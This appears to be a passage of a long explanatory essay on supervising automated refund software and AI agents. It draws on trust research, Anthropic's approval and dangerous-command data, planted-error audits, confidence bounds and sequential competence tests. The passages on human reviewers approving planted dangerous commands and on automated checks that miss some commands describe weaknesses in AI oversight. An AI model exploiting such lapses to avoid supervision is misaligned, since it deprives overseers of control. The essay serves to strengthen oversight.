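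The files did change the agents' behaviour. The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. The agents ran on models from 2025, so newer models may benefit either more or less from these files.

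The evidence on whether context files save time and computation is also mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which they did. It argues that how the agent receives the file matters, and compares loading the whole file every time with letting the agent look up relevant parts.

Some methods go further and let the agent revise its own instructions as it works. One is Agentic Context Engineering (2025), which Gloaguen and colleagues list among approaches that might produce more useful files. If the refund software worked this way, the shop would have to treat every revision as a change to the behaviour, even though no employee had made it.

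The coding results suggest that an instruction can change what the shop's software does without improving its decisions, so the employee can't judge a correction by whether the software follows it.

### One correction from error to regression test

Suppose a customer's lamp arrives at a pickup point, a corner shop that holds parcels, on 1 May. She collects it on 12 May and asks for a refund on 5 June. The shop that sold the lamp accepts returns for 30 days after the customer receives the goods. The software counts 35 days from 1 May and refuses the refund. The employee counts 24 days from 12 May and pays it.

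To correct the behaviour, the employee compares this claim with a stored one that the software rightly refused as late. The obvious difference is that the other parcel went to a home address. The employee writes a first rule:

*If the parcel went to a pickup point, accept the claim even after 30 days.*

Before using it, the employee runs a regression test, which checks that cases the software used to get right still come out right after a change. The shop has 40 stored cases with known answers. In two of them, the customer collected a parcel from a pickup point the day after it arrived and asked for a refund 50 days later. The new rule would pay both. It is too broad, so the employee narrows it:

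*If the parcel went to a pickup point, accept the claim if the customer collected the parcel no more than 30 days earlier.*

All 40 stored cases now come out right. The employee then runs the corrected software on the 1,000 requests from March, all of which somebody had reviewed, and seven decisions change. Six of the changes match corrections the employee made by hand in March. In the seventh, the rule accepts a claim for a clearance lamp that the shop had sold as non-returnable. The software had refused this claim as late, and the rule replaced that refusal with a payment before the software checked anything else.

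The second rule fails because it replaces the whole decision when only the date calculation was wrong. The third version corrects just that step:

*If the parcel went to a pickup point, count the 30 days from the day of collection.*

The software now pays the six claims and refuses the claim for the clearance lamp. At $50 an error, the correction would save about $300 in a month like March. The employee adds the original claim and the lamp claim to the stored cases, along with two invented claims made 30 and 31 days after collection.

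Richards describes a similar choice about the rule that anything with black spots is a leopard. The expert can add exceptions for toads and whatever else turns up, or replace the rule with a new one, that a leopard has black spots and growls. Adding exceptions is quicker and leaves earlier work unchanged. Rewriting is better when the original reason was wrong, as it was in the employee's first two attempts.

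If the shop puts the third rule into code, the rule can affect only parcels sent to pickup points. If the shop adds it to a language model's written instructions, the model might also start counting from the wrong date for home deliveries, so the employee should check for changes in decisions that don't involve pickup points.

A regression test covers only the kinds of case stored in it. An employee who keeps rewording an instruction until all 40 cases pass may end up with one that works for those 40 and little else, so the shop should set aside some reviewed requests and use them only for a final check. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a further safeguard, in which the system gives a warning whenever a case differs from earlier ones. The employee then doesn't need to write rules for situations that may never occur.

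### Which evidence survives a change

The shop may have had a record of several thousand decisions before this correction. How much of that record still counts depends on which decisions the correction could have changed.

**The old record still counts** where the change can't have had any effect. A rule in code for pickup points doesn't affect home deliveries, so the shop keeps their record and starts a new count only for pickup points. Some ripple-down systems kept a separate record for each rule, so adding a new rule didn't reset the records of older ones. Richards describes a feature called "credentials", which counted how often a rule had applied and how often the pathologist had accepted the result.

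Changing the threshold also leaves the record usable. Suppose the software pays without approval when its confidence is above 0.9, and the shop is considering lowering this to 0.8. Last month 120 proposals had confidence between the two values, and the employee changed nine of them. This correction rate of 7.5% is well above the 4% at which review pays for itself, so the shop should keep the threshold at 0.9. It can learn this from the log without trying the new setting on any customer.

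**The old record needs discounting** when the shop changes written instructions or stored examples, because the effects may spread. The shop can measure how far they spread by running the new version on old requests. Let e be the old error rate on those requests and d the share of decisions that change. Each changed decision can add or remove at most one error, so

e − d ≤ new error rate ≤ e + d

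If the software made 30 errors in 1,000 decisions and the new version changes 10 of those decisions, it makes between 20 and 40 errors on the same requests. The employee can find the exact number by reading the 10 changed decisions, which costs $20. If eight changes fix errors and two introduce new ones, the new version makes 24 errors, or 2.4%.

This result comes from old requests, and July's requests may differ. The shop should also compare the logs, because a correction can make the process worse without changing the decision. If the software gives varying answers to the same request, some decisions will change even without a correction, and the shop can see how many by running the old version twice on the same requests.

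**The shop starts counting again** when it retrains the model or the vendor replaces it. Agreement on 1,000 old requests is encouraging, but the old record was useful mainly for predicting how the old model would handle new requests, and a different model may fail on different ones. The shop should supervise the new model more heavily until it has its own record. The old requests and their corrected answers are still useful as a test, and what the shop has learned about its customers, its fraudsters and the cost of its errors still applies.

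Frequent corrections therefore leave each version of the instructions with a short record. If the shop revises them every week, each version handles only about 250 requests before the next one replaces it. Costly errors need correcting at once, but the shop can save the small ones for a monthly revision.

### Why adjusting software can raise trust by itself

Employees who correct the software may come to trust it more, and not only because it has improved. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged and 76% when they could adjust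 each one by up to 10 points.

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it, 71% when they could adjust it by 10 or by 5 points, and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. Even if every 2-point adjustment had been in the right direction, the model's average error would have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5.

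In a third experiment, all participants made 10 predictions with the model and learned how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust the model's predictions then had more confidence in the model, relative to their confidence in themselves, than those who hadn't. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the others. But the model was the same for everyone, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that participants' adjustments often made its predictions worse.

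The extra trust was useful in these experiments because the model predicted better than the participants did. In the second round of the third experiment, people who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 points on average, while those who adjusted the model's predictions by up to 10 points were wrong by 17.9. The refund shop doesn't know in advance whether its software is better than its employee. If the software is worse, the same rise in trust will lead the employee to let more errors through.

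The participants also changed only individual predictions, not the model, so the experiments don't show how people react to writing a lasting rule. Writing one probably gives them at least as much sense of control. Once the tests have passed, an employee who has just written the pickup-point rule has good reason to trust the software more with pickup points, but no new reason to trust it with forged receipts. The shop can reduce the risk of misplaced trust by having a colleague who didn't write the rule read the decisions it changed.

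## Whether the supervisor's trust follows reliability

An employee who has reviewed the software's refund decisions since March will have an opinion of it by June. That opinion affects how carefully the employee reads each new decision, and therefore how many errors the employee records. If the employee trusts the software too much, it will look more reliable in the record than it is, and the shop may reduce supervision too soon.

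### How trust forms and changes

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An employee can distrust the software and still accept its decisions because 40 customers are waiting.

They also describe two properties of trust besides calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's ability changes. Resolution is poor if the software's reliability falls from 99% to 90% and the employee reads its decisions only slightly more carefully. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or a particular moment. Suppose the software handles 99% of late parcels correctly and 85% of damage claims. An employee who considers it "about 95% right" will check the parcels too closely and the damage claims too loosely, even if 95% is the correct average.

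People base their trust in automation on what it has done (performance), how it works (process) and why somebody built it (purpose). Trust between people often begins with performance, but trust in automation can begin with purpose, because people usually get a description of the product before they have any record of its performance. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of the three can be volatile. An employee who has read the logs as well as the results can see whether three errors in a week have a common cause, and so has less reason to overreact to them.

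Trust and reliance also affect each other. People who distrust automation don't use it, so they never see the evidence that might change their minds. People who trust it highly check it less often, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A small difference in initial trust between two people can therefore become a large one. If the shop requires approval before each action, even a distrustful employee sees every decision. This doesn't prevent excessive trust, though, because an employee who skims the decisions will find fewer errors and conclude that the automation makes fewer.

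Trust also lags behind changes in reliability. After a temporary failure, it falls over time and then recovers gradually. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until the operators understand it and learn to work around it. If a vendor replaces the shop's software overnight, the employee may spend weeks reviewing the new version's decisions with the level of care that suited the old one.

Choosing a suspicious person as supervisor may not help. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. The more trusting people detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the less trusting. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

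### Trust in software that is still learning

Refund software changes as the employee corrects it, so the employee has to keep reassessing it. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, studied people in a similar position. People chose whether to tell a robot what to do or evaluate what it had done based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their emerging trust in it. If trust affects how people teach, it can also affect what the robot learns.

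Teaching itself also seems to raise trust. Chi and Malle (2024) tested this directly and found the result stated in their title, *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people use an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its predictions.

But people also respond when they see a learner get worse. In one experiment, 60 people each taught a robot to recognise objects and tested it over five sessions. Their trust fell significantly if the robot forgot objects it had already learned. They could see this because they kept testing it. The shop's employee would notice a similar loss only by rerunning old requests.

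For *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008), Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton studied test users of CALO, a complex assistant that learned and adapted. They identified eight themes that affected users' trust, and concluded that an agent able to explain itself could address most of their concerns. The study is useful evidence about what makes people willing to use a learning assistant, but it doesn't establish that explanations help people trust the assistant only when it is right.

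A more recent experiment suggests that explanations can do the opposite. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. An assistant that is usually right would still help such users on average. But a supervisor is there to catch the software's errors, and those are the cases in which the explanations made people less accurate.

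### The effect of a visible error

A supervisor who reads every decision sees all of the software's obvious mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how seeing an algorithm's mistakes affects whether people choose to use it. In their first experiment, 361 participants acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. One group first made 15 predictions and saw how far off they were, a second saw a statistical model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for the next 10 students.

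Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model's average error was 23.1 percentile points and their own was 26.7. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

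The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, where the model's error was about half theirs. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Dietvorst and colleagues also let people choose between the model and another participant. Here too, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it, though they seemed more willing to choose it over another participant than over themselves. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is only suggestive, but it gives the shop a reason to be careful, because an employee whose job the software might replace could judge it more harshly than a colleague would.

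Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and describe the earlier evidence as mixed. The two findings are compatible if people's preference depends on whether they have seen the algorithm err. In the admissions experiment, people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves, but this difference disappeared once people had watched the model err.

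Predicting a student's success is also unusually hard, so the model's errors were visible nearly every time. An employee supervising refund software that is right 97 times in 100 would see far fewer errors. The employee may trust the software too little in the first weeks, when errors are frequent, but once errors become rare, the greater danger is inattention.

### How people supervise coding agents

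The best data on supervision in daily use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent's default was to ask for approval before each action, but users could turn on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more frequent too. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

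Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The most common reason for interrupting, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

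The figures could also mean that people get tired of clicking and turn the approval requests off. Interruptions would then rise because users could no longer refuse an action beforehand, even if they were paying less attention. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approval. There may also be a selection effect, since people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

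Deciding between the explanations requires knowing what share of the turns that needed an interruption got one. An interruption rate of 9% is excellent if 10% of turns needed one and poor if 30% did.

Later figures suggest that users approve single actions out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate could still be correct, because most commands are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with. But Anthropic also tested attention directly, by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about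 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic used this result to defend a commercial decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than developers have in their own projects. Even so, 5% is very low for a command meant to look dangerous.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11%. The human reviewers stopped only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

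The shop's employee is more like someone approving commands than someone reading a plan. About 50 short, similar decisions come up each working day, and nearly all of them are right.

### Complacency, even among experts

Psychologists call this loss of attention complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An employee who answers the telephone while approving refunds is in this situation. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

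Expertise only partly protects against trusting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were always right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product might err less often, but a supervisor's experience is similar in that a run of good results comes before the error that matters.

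Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult the language model GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model and that the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the other group about 14 points less.

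In research described by Columbia DBMI, however, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. The experiments used different cases and presented the advice differently, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Since some experts resist wrong advice and others follow it, the shop can't infer its employee's attention from experience or training and has to measure it.

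### What a falling correction rate can mean

If the employee never changes a correct decision, then

correction rate = error rate × share of errors caught

The shop's correction rate fell from 8% in March to 3% in June. If the employee caught every error in March, then by June there were fewer errors to catch, or the employee was missing some, or both.

| June, 1,000 decisions | Better software | Less attentive employee |
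|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 30 | 80 |
| Share caught | 100% | 37.5% |
| Corrections recorded | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 50 |
| Loss from those errors | $0 | $2,500 |

In both cases the record seems to justify less review. Less review is right if the software has improved. But if the employee has stopped paying attention, the software still makes $4,000 worth of errors a month, and a careful review would still be worth twice its cost. The shop can't tell which has happened from the correction rate, so it needs evidence about the employee as well.

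### Planted errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the real decisions and count how many the employee catches. Suppose the shop plants 20 errors in June and the employee catches 14, or 70%. If the employee catches real errors at the same rate, the 30 real corrections imply that the software made about 30 / 0.7 = 43 real errors, of which the employee missed 13. The software's error rate is then 4.3%, not 3%, and the missed errors cost the shop about $650.

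The review costs $2,000 and currently prevents $1,500 in losses, but it would prevent about $2,150 if the employee were fully attentive. So the shop should find out whether the review can be improved before reducing it.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the employee catches 14, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and the number of real errors anywhere from 34 to 66. If the shop planted 100 errors and the employee caught 70, the range for real errors would narrow to between 38 and 50. The shop could spread the 100 over five months, though the employee's attention may change during that time.

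The shop should start planting errors in the first month, because it needs to know whether the catch rate has changed. If the employee also caught 70% in March, the true error rate then was 8% / 0.7 = 11.4%. The fall to 4.3% would reflect a real improvement in the software, even though both months' records understated the errors.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. A $3,500 refund for a $35 lamp is so obviously wrong that catching it shows little about how carefully the employee checks. The best source is the software's own past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed. The shop should include each important kind of mistake, since an employee may catch every wrong date but miss forged receipts. The payment system must hold the planted decisions so that no money is paid if the employee approves one. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the request was dangerous, so approving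 it did no harm. The shop must also leave planted errors out of the correction rate.

It is fairer to tell the employee that the shop plants errors, without saying when. Both the warning and the planting itself may make the employee more attentive. With 43 real errors in 1,000 decisions, the employee meets an error about every 23 decisions. Adding 20 planted errors makes that about every 16. The measured catch rate may therefore be better than the rate without planting, and the shop shouldn't assume that it will last if the planting stops.

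### A second blind reviewer

A second employee can judge some of the same requests without seeing the software's decision or the first employee's verdict. Hiding both removes the kind of suggestion that the radiologists found hard to resist. Each judgement will cost more than $2, because the second employee has to work out the answer from scratch.

Suppose the second employee judges 500 randomly chosen requests from June. Among these, the first employee had caught 15 of the software's errors. The second catches 16, including 12 of those 15. The first employee therefore caught 75% of the errors the second found. If that rate applies to all errors in the sample, there were 15 / 0.75 = 20 errors, or 4% of the requests. Together the two employees found 19, so both missed about one. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

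The estimate assumes that the two employees miss errors independently. If neither can recognise a good forgery, they will miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. One reason to use both tests is that planted forgeries would reveal this weakness, while a second reviewer may find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Someone also has to settle disagreements between the two employees, because the second can be wrong too.

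### Time per review

It takes almost no extra work to log how long the employee spends on each decision. If the median falls from 60 seconds to 20, the employee may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading. The shop can learn more from how the times vary between decisions than from the median. A skilled employee will usually still slow down for a blurred photograph or an order with two deliveries, whereas someone approving from habit takes about the same time over everything.

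Some approval times are too short for any real review. If checking a damage claim means opening a photograph, and the employee approved the claim in four seconds without opening it, the shop should count that decision as unreviewed. A long approval time is weak evidence of review, since the employee may have left the request open while doing something else. A sufficient review is harder to define, though Utah has drafted a definition of meaningful review.

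If the tests show that attention has fallen, the shop can change the conditions of the work before blaming the employee. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest setting aside time for reviewing, with no telephone to answer. Anthropic's figures suggest splitting the day's 50 decisions into two sittings, though Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention. The shop can try these changes for a month and compare the share of planted errors caught with the share caught before.

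## How much supervised success is enough

Once the shop knows what share of errors its employee catches, it can use the record to judge the software. To decide whether to reduce review, it needs to know the highest error rate that is plausible given the record and the error rate below which review costs more than it saves.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the software errs with probability p on each request, and the result of one execution has no bearing on the next. The chance that n executions contain no error is then (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 5%, 50 executions are all correct about 8% of the time, so a clean run of 50 doesn't rule that rate out. The usual convention is to rule out an error rate only if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

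upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean executions | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a fault of 1 in 1,000 has not yet appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 4% | 93% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | less than 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

A record of 250 executions without an error is good evidence against an error rate of 2%, but almost no evidence against one of 0.1%. Utah's threshold for prescription renewals is also 250.

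Dividing errors by executions gives an error rate of zero when there have been no errors. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call that estimate likely optimistic, so they recommend an upper bound instead. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if the record contains one error and 6.3 if it contains two. In June the employee corrected 30 decisions in 1,000. Even if the employee caught every error, the upper bound is just over 4%, so the record doesn't quite rule out the break-even rate.

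The bound also covers only the errors somebody noticed. If the employee catches 70% of errors, the bound on all errors after 250 decisions without a correction is 1.2% / 0.7 = 1.7%.

### Starting beliefs and old results

The upper bound ignores whatever the shop knew before the first execution. A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about the error rate and updates it as results arrive. The belief usually takes the form of a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b act like counts of errors and correct decisions. The average error rate under this belief is a / (a + b). After e errors and s correct decisions, the shop adds them to the counts:

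Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + e, b + s)

A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every error rate as equally likely. After 250 clean executions it becomes Beta(1, 251), which has a mean of 0.4% and puts 95% probability on an error rate below 1.2%. The earlier method also gave 1.2%, but only as the error rate above which the clean record would be surprising. The Bayesian result assigns a probability to the error rate itself, and it depends on the starting belief.

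| Starting belief | 95% sure after 50 clean executions | After 250 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, Beta(1, 1) | below 5.7% | below 1.2% | below 0.3% |
| About 1% errors, Beta(1, 99) | below 2.0% | below 0.9% | below 0.3% |
| About 10% errors, Beta(2, 18) | below 6.7% | below 1.8% | below 0.5% |

The choice of starting belief matters a lot after 50 executions and little after 1,000. A shop that starts with the optimistic belief from a vendor's brochure could end close supervision weeks earlier than its own evidence justifies.

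In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter, a game developer, describes keeping a separate Beta distribution for each of his AI agents and each kind of task. An approval counts as a full success only if the user left the draft unchanged. If the user rewrote 16% to 40% of the text, it counts as 0.3 of a success. Before he began discounting edited drafts, agents gained autonomy through mediocre work that users fixed without complaint.

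He also counts each rejection twice, because a wrong action does more harm than a needless question. This is harder to defend because it inflates the estimated error rate. Software that errs in 4% of cases would get 8 points of failure for every 96 of success, which looks like an error rate of 7.7%. The harm an error does matters, but it's clearer to leave it out of the estimate and consider it when deciding what to do.

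Old results may deserve less weight than new ones, since customers and frauds change, but discounting them limits how much evidence any record can provide. If each new execution shrinks the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the record never counts for more than 100 executions, and even software that never errs can't get the upper bound on its error rate below about 3%. Schachter's milder discount cuts the weight of a record by 5% a day if it has had no new result for a week, so an idle record loses half its weight in about two weeks.

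Another approach is to estimate the probability that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence in the car was 84.4% without any evidence from the old area. Including 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raised it to 89.9%, and more old evidence would have added very little. The same reasoning applies when a correction has changed the software and only part of its record carries over.

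### When reviewing stops paying for itself

Reviewing a decision pays for itself while

error rate × loss per error × catch rate > cost of a review

With a $50 loss, a $2 review and an employee who catches everything, the break-even error rate is 4%. It takes 74 clean executions, or $148 of reviewing, to bring the upper bound down to that level. If an error costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.04%. The shop then needs about 7,500 clean executions, which cost $15,000 to review. In general, the number of clean executions needed is about

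3 × loss per error / cost of a review

The catch rate doesn't appear in this formula because its two effects cancel. An employee who misses errors makes the record weaker evidence, but also makes review less useful.

The rule determines only whether review is worth its cost, not whether the software is good enough to use. Suppose the software errs in 8% of cases and the employee catches only half of the errors. Review then only breaks even, and without it the shop loses $4,000 a month. The software isn't ready to work alone, so the shop should improve the review or take the task back.

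The upper bound may also not be the right figure to compare with the break-even rate. A shop that only wants to minimise its expected cost should use the average, which starting from Beta(1, 1) falls below 4% after 24 clean executions, not 74. A wrong decision close to the break-even rate also costs almost nothing. If the true rate in June was 4.05%, ending review would cost the shop about two and a half cents per request. There is no special reason to require 95% here. The better argument for waiting longer is that review also produces information, which an expected-cost calculation for a single decision leaves out.

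### The value of what a review teaches

Suppose that, after some early successes, the shop thinks there is an 80% chance that the software errs in 1% of cases and a 20% chance that it errs in 10%. The average is 2.8%, which is low enough to stop reviewing under the rule. But if the true error rate is 10%, stopping costs $5 a request in errors and saves only $2 in reviewing, a net loss of $3,000 a month.

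The shop could review another 50 requests first and continue full review if it finds three or more errors. This costs $100 and should prevent about $70 of errors, for a net cost of about $30. Bad software would fail this test 89% of the time, and good software only about 1% of the time. On average, the test is worth about $500 for each month that the shop would otherwise have let the software run unreviewed.

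Reviews also lead to corrections. The pickup-point rule saved about $300 a month, and the shop wrote it only because someone read the claim that went wrong. If one error in ten leads to a correction worth $300, each error found is worth $30 on top of the $50 it would have cost. The break-even rate then falls from 4% to 2.5%, and the number of clean executions needed rises from 74 to about 120.

Schachter's system decides when to ask the user by multiplying the stakes, the estimated chance of error and the uncertainty of that estimate. The product is a reasonable measure of how much there is to learn, but it understates the potential loss as the record grows, because the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Software known from thousands of decisions to err in 8% of cases would score close to zero, although reviewing it still saves the shop $2 a request. Schachter also requires a minimum trust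 score, but that minimum is the same whatever an error costs.

### Looking at the record more than once

The figure of 74 clean executions is valid only if the shop decides in advance which 74 will count. In practice, a manager is likely to look at the record every few days and end the review once it contains 74 clean decisions in a row. Software that errs in 4% of cases has a 5% chance of handling a preselected 74 without an error, but an 89% chance of producing a clean run of 74 somewhere in a month of 1,000 decisions. The longer the manager waits for a clean run, the more likely the software is to produce one by chance.

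The shop can use a sequential test, which remains valid however often the manager checks the record. The test keeps a score that compares how well two error rates explain the record, for example a good rate of 2% and the break-even rate of 4%. The score starts at zero. Each correct decision adds ln(0.98 / 0.96), or about 0.021, and each error subtracts ln(0.04 / 0.02), or about 0.69. The shop reduces review when the score reaches ln(20), or about 3.0. Software with an error rate of 4% or more has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching that score.

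This protection lengthens supervision. Software that makes no errors now needs 146 supervised decisions instead of 74, and each error adds about 34 more. Software that errs in 1% of cases will need about 220 decisions on average, and software that errs in 2% will need about 470.

Medical trainees can be judged on far fewer cases because their failure rates are higher, and it is much easier to tell 20% from 40% than 2% from 4%. *Learning curve for flexible bronchoscope-guided orotracheal intubation for anesthesiology residents* used a sequential test with an acceptable failure rate of 20% and an unacceptable one of 40%. It calculated a minimum of 19 procedures, with a 10% chance of each kind of wrong verdict.

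### The learning-curve CUSUM

A test that counts every past result is hard on learners, who fail often at the start. The standard CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart has a different problem. It assumes that performance is adequate and raises an alarm when it worsens, so a beginner would set it off constantly. Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, reversed the assumption. Their learning-curve CUSUM (LC-CUSUM) assumes that the trainee is not yet competent and signals when there is enough evidence of competence.

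The score rises with each success and falls with each failure, but never below zero, so a bad start doesn't count against the trainee for ever. With p0 as the acceptable failure rate and d as the smallest excess over it that matters, the changes are:

success: + ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p0 − d))

failure: − ln((p0 + d) / p0)

*Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* (Waldstein, Bouché and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to two trainees who chose the size of artificial hip sockets from X-rays. A choice more than one size off counted as a failure. The acceptable failure rate was 15% and d was 7.5%, so a success adds 0.092 to the score and a failure subtracts 0.405. A trainee passes when the score reaches 1.63. Here is an invented run with these settings.

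| Cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 successes | 0.92 |
| 11–12 | 2 failures | 0.11 |
| 13 | Failure | 0 (without the floor, −0.29) |
| 14–25 | 12 successes | 1.11 |
| 26 | Failure | 0.70 |
| 27–37 | 11 successes | 1.72, so the trainee passes |

The quickest way to pass from zero is 18 successes in a row, and each failure cancels between four and five successes. The same weights would be far too lenient for refunds. With an acceptable error rate of 2% and a d of 2%, one error cancels about 34 correct decisions, as in the sequential test above.

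The two real trainees took longer. Waldstein and colleagues first scored them against an experienced surgeon's plan, which the trainees saw after each case. The resident passed at case 66 and the medical student at case 94. When scored against the implant the surgeon used in the operation, the resident passed only at case 103, and the student didn't pass within the 120 cases. Waldstein and colleagues attributed the student's result to a lack of feedback, since the trainees never saw the final implant size.

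A medical trainee can pass by learning to agree with the supervisor without becoming equally good at predicting what the patient needs. Even current medical assessments often rely on the supervisor's view. For example, *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* scores each case by the supervising endoscopist's impression. Similarly, if the shop counts a refund as correct whenever the employee approves it, software trained on the employee's past decisions could pass while copying the employee's mistakes. This is one more reason to compare approvals with later facts.

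#### What affects the verdict

The acceptable failure rate has a large effect on who passes. Campbell, Hecker and colleagues (2014), in *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, had six students each make 60 attempts to place a catheter in a model of a dog's leg. When the acceptable failure rate was 10%, three students passed, after 26, 32 and 48 attempts. When it was 25%, five passed. One student came close to passing at the 10% rate, failed once, and then needed ten more successes in a row. For software, using the cost rule to choose the rate is less arbitrary than asking an expert what seems acceptable.

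The choice of cases matters too. In *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, by Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues (2021), four of seven residents passed, after treating between 46 and 82 ovaries. Senior physicians had given them straightforward cases while they were learning, with younger patients on average. That is good teaching, but successes on easy cases are weaker evidence of skill on hard ones. Different parts of a job also take different amounts of practice. In *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, an operator passed after 20 scans for one sign of endometriosis and only after 44 for another.

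Each return to the floor at zero also gives a poor performer a fresh start, so the chance of a wrong pass grows with the number of cases. Waldstein and colleagues used 10,000 simulated series to choose their limit. A trainee with a 30% failure rate had a 10% chance of passing within 120 cases. Software that handles 1,000 requests a month has many more chances to pass wrongly, so the shop would have to set a higher limit using simulations of its own volume.

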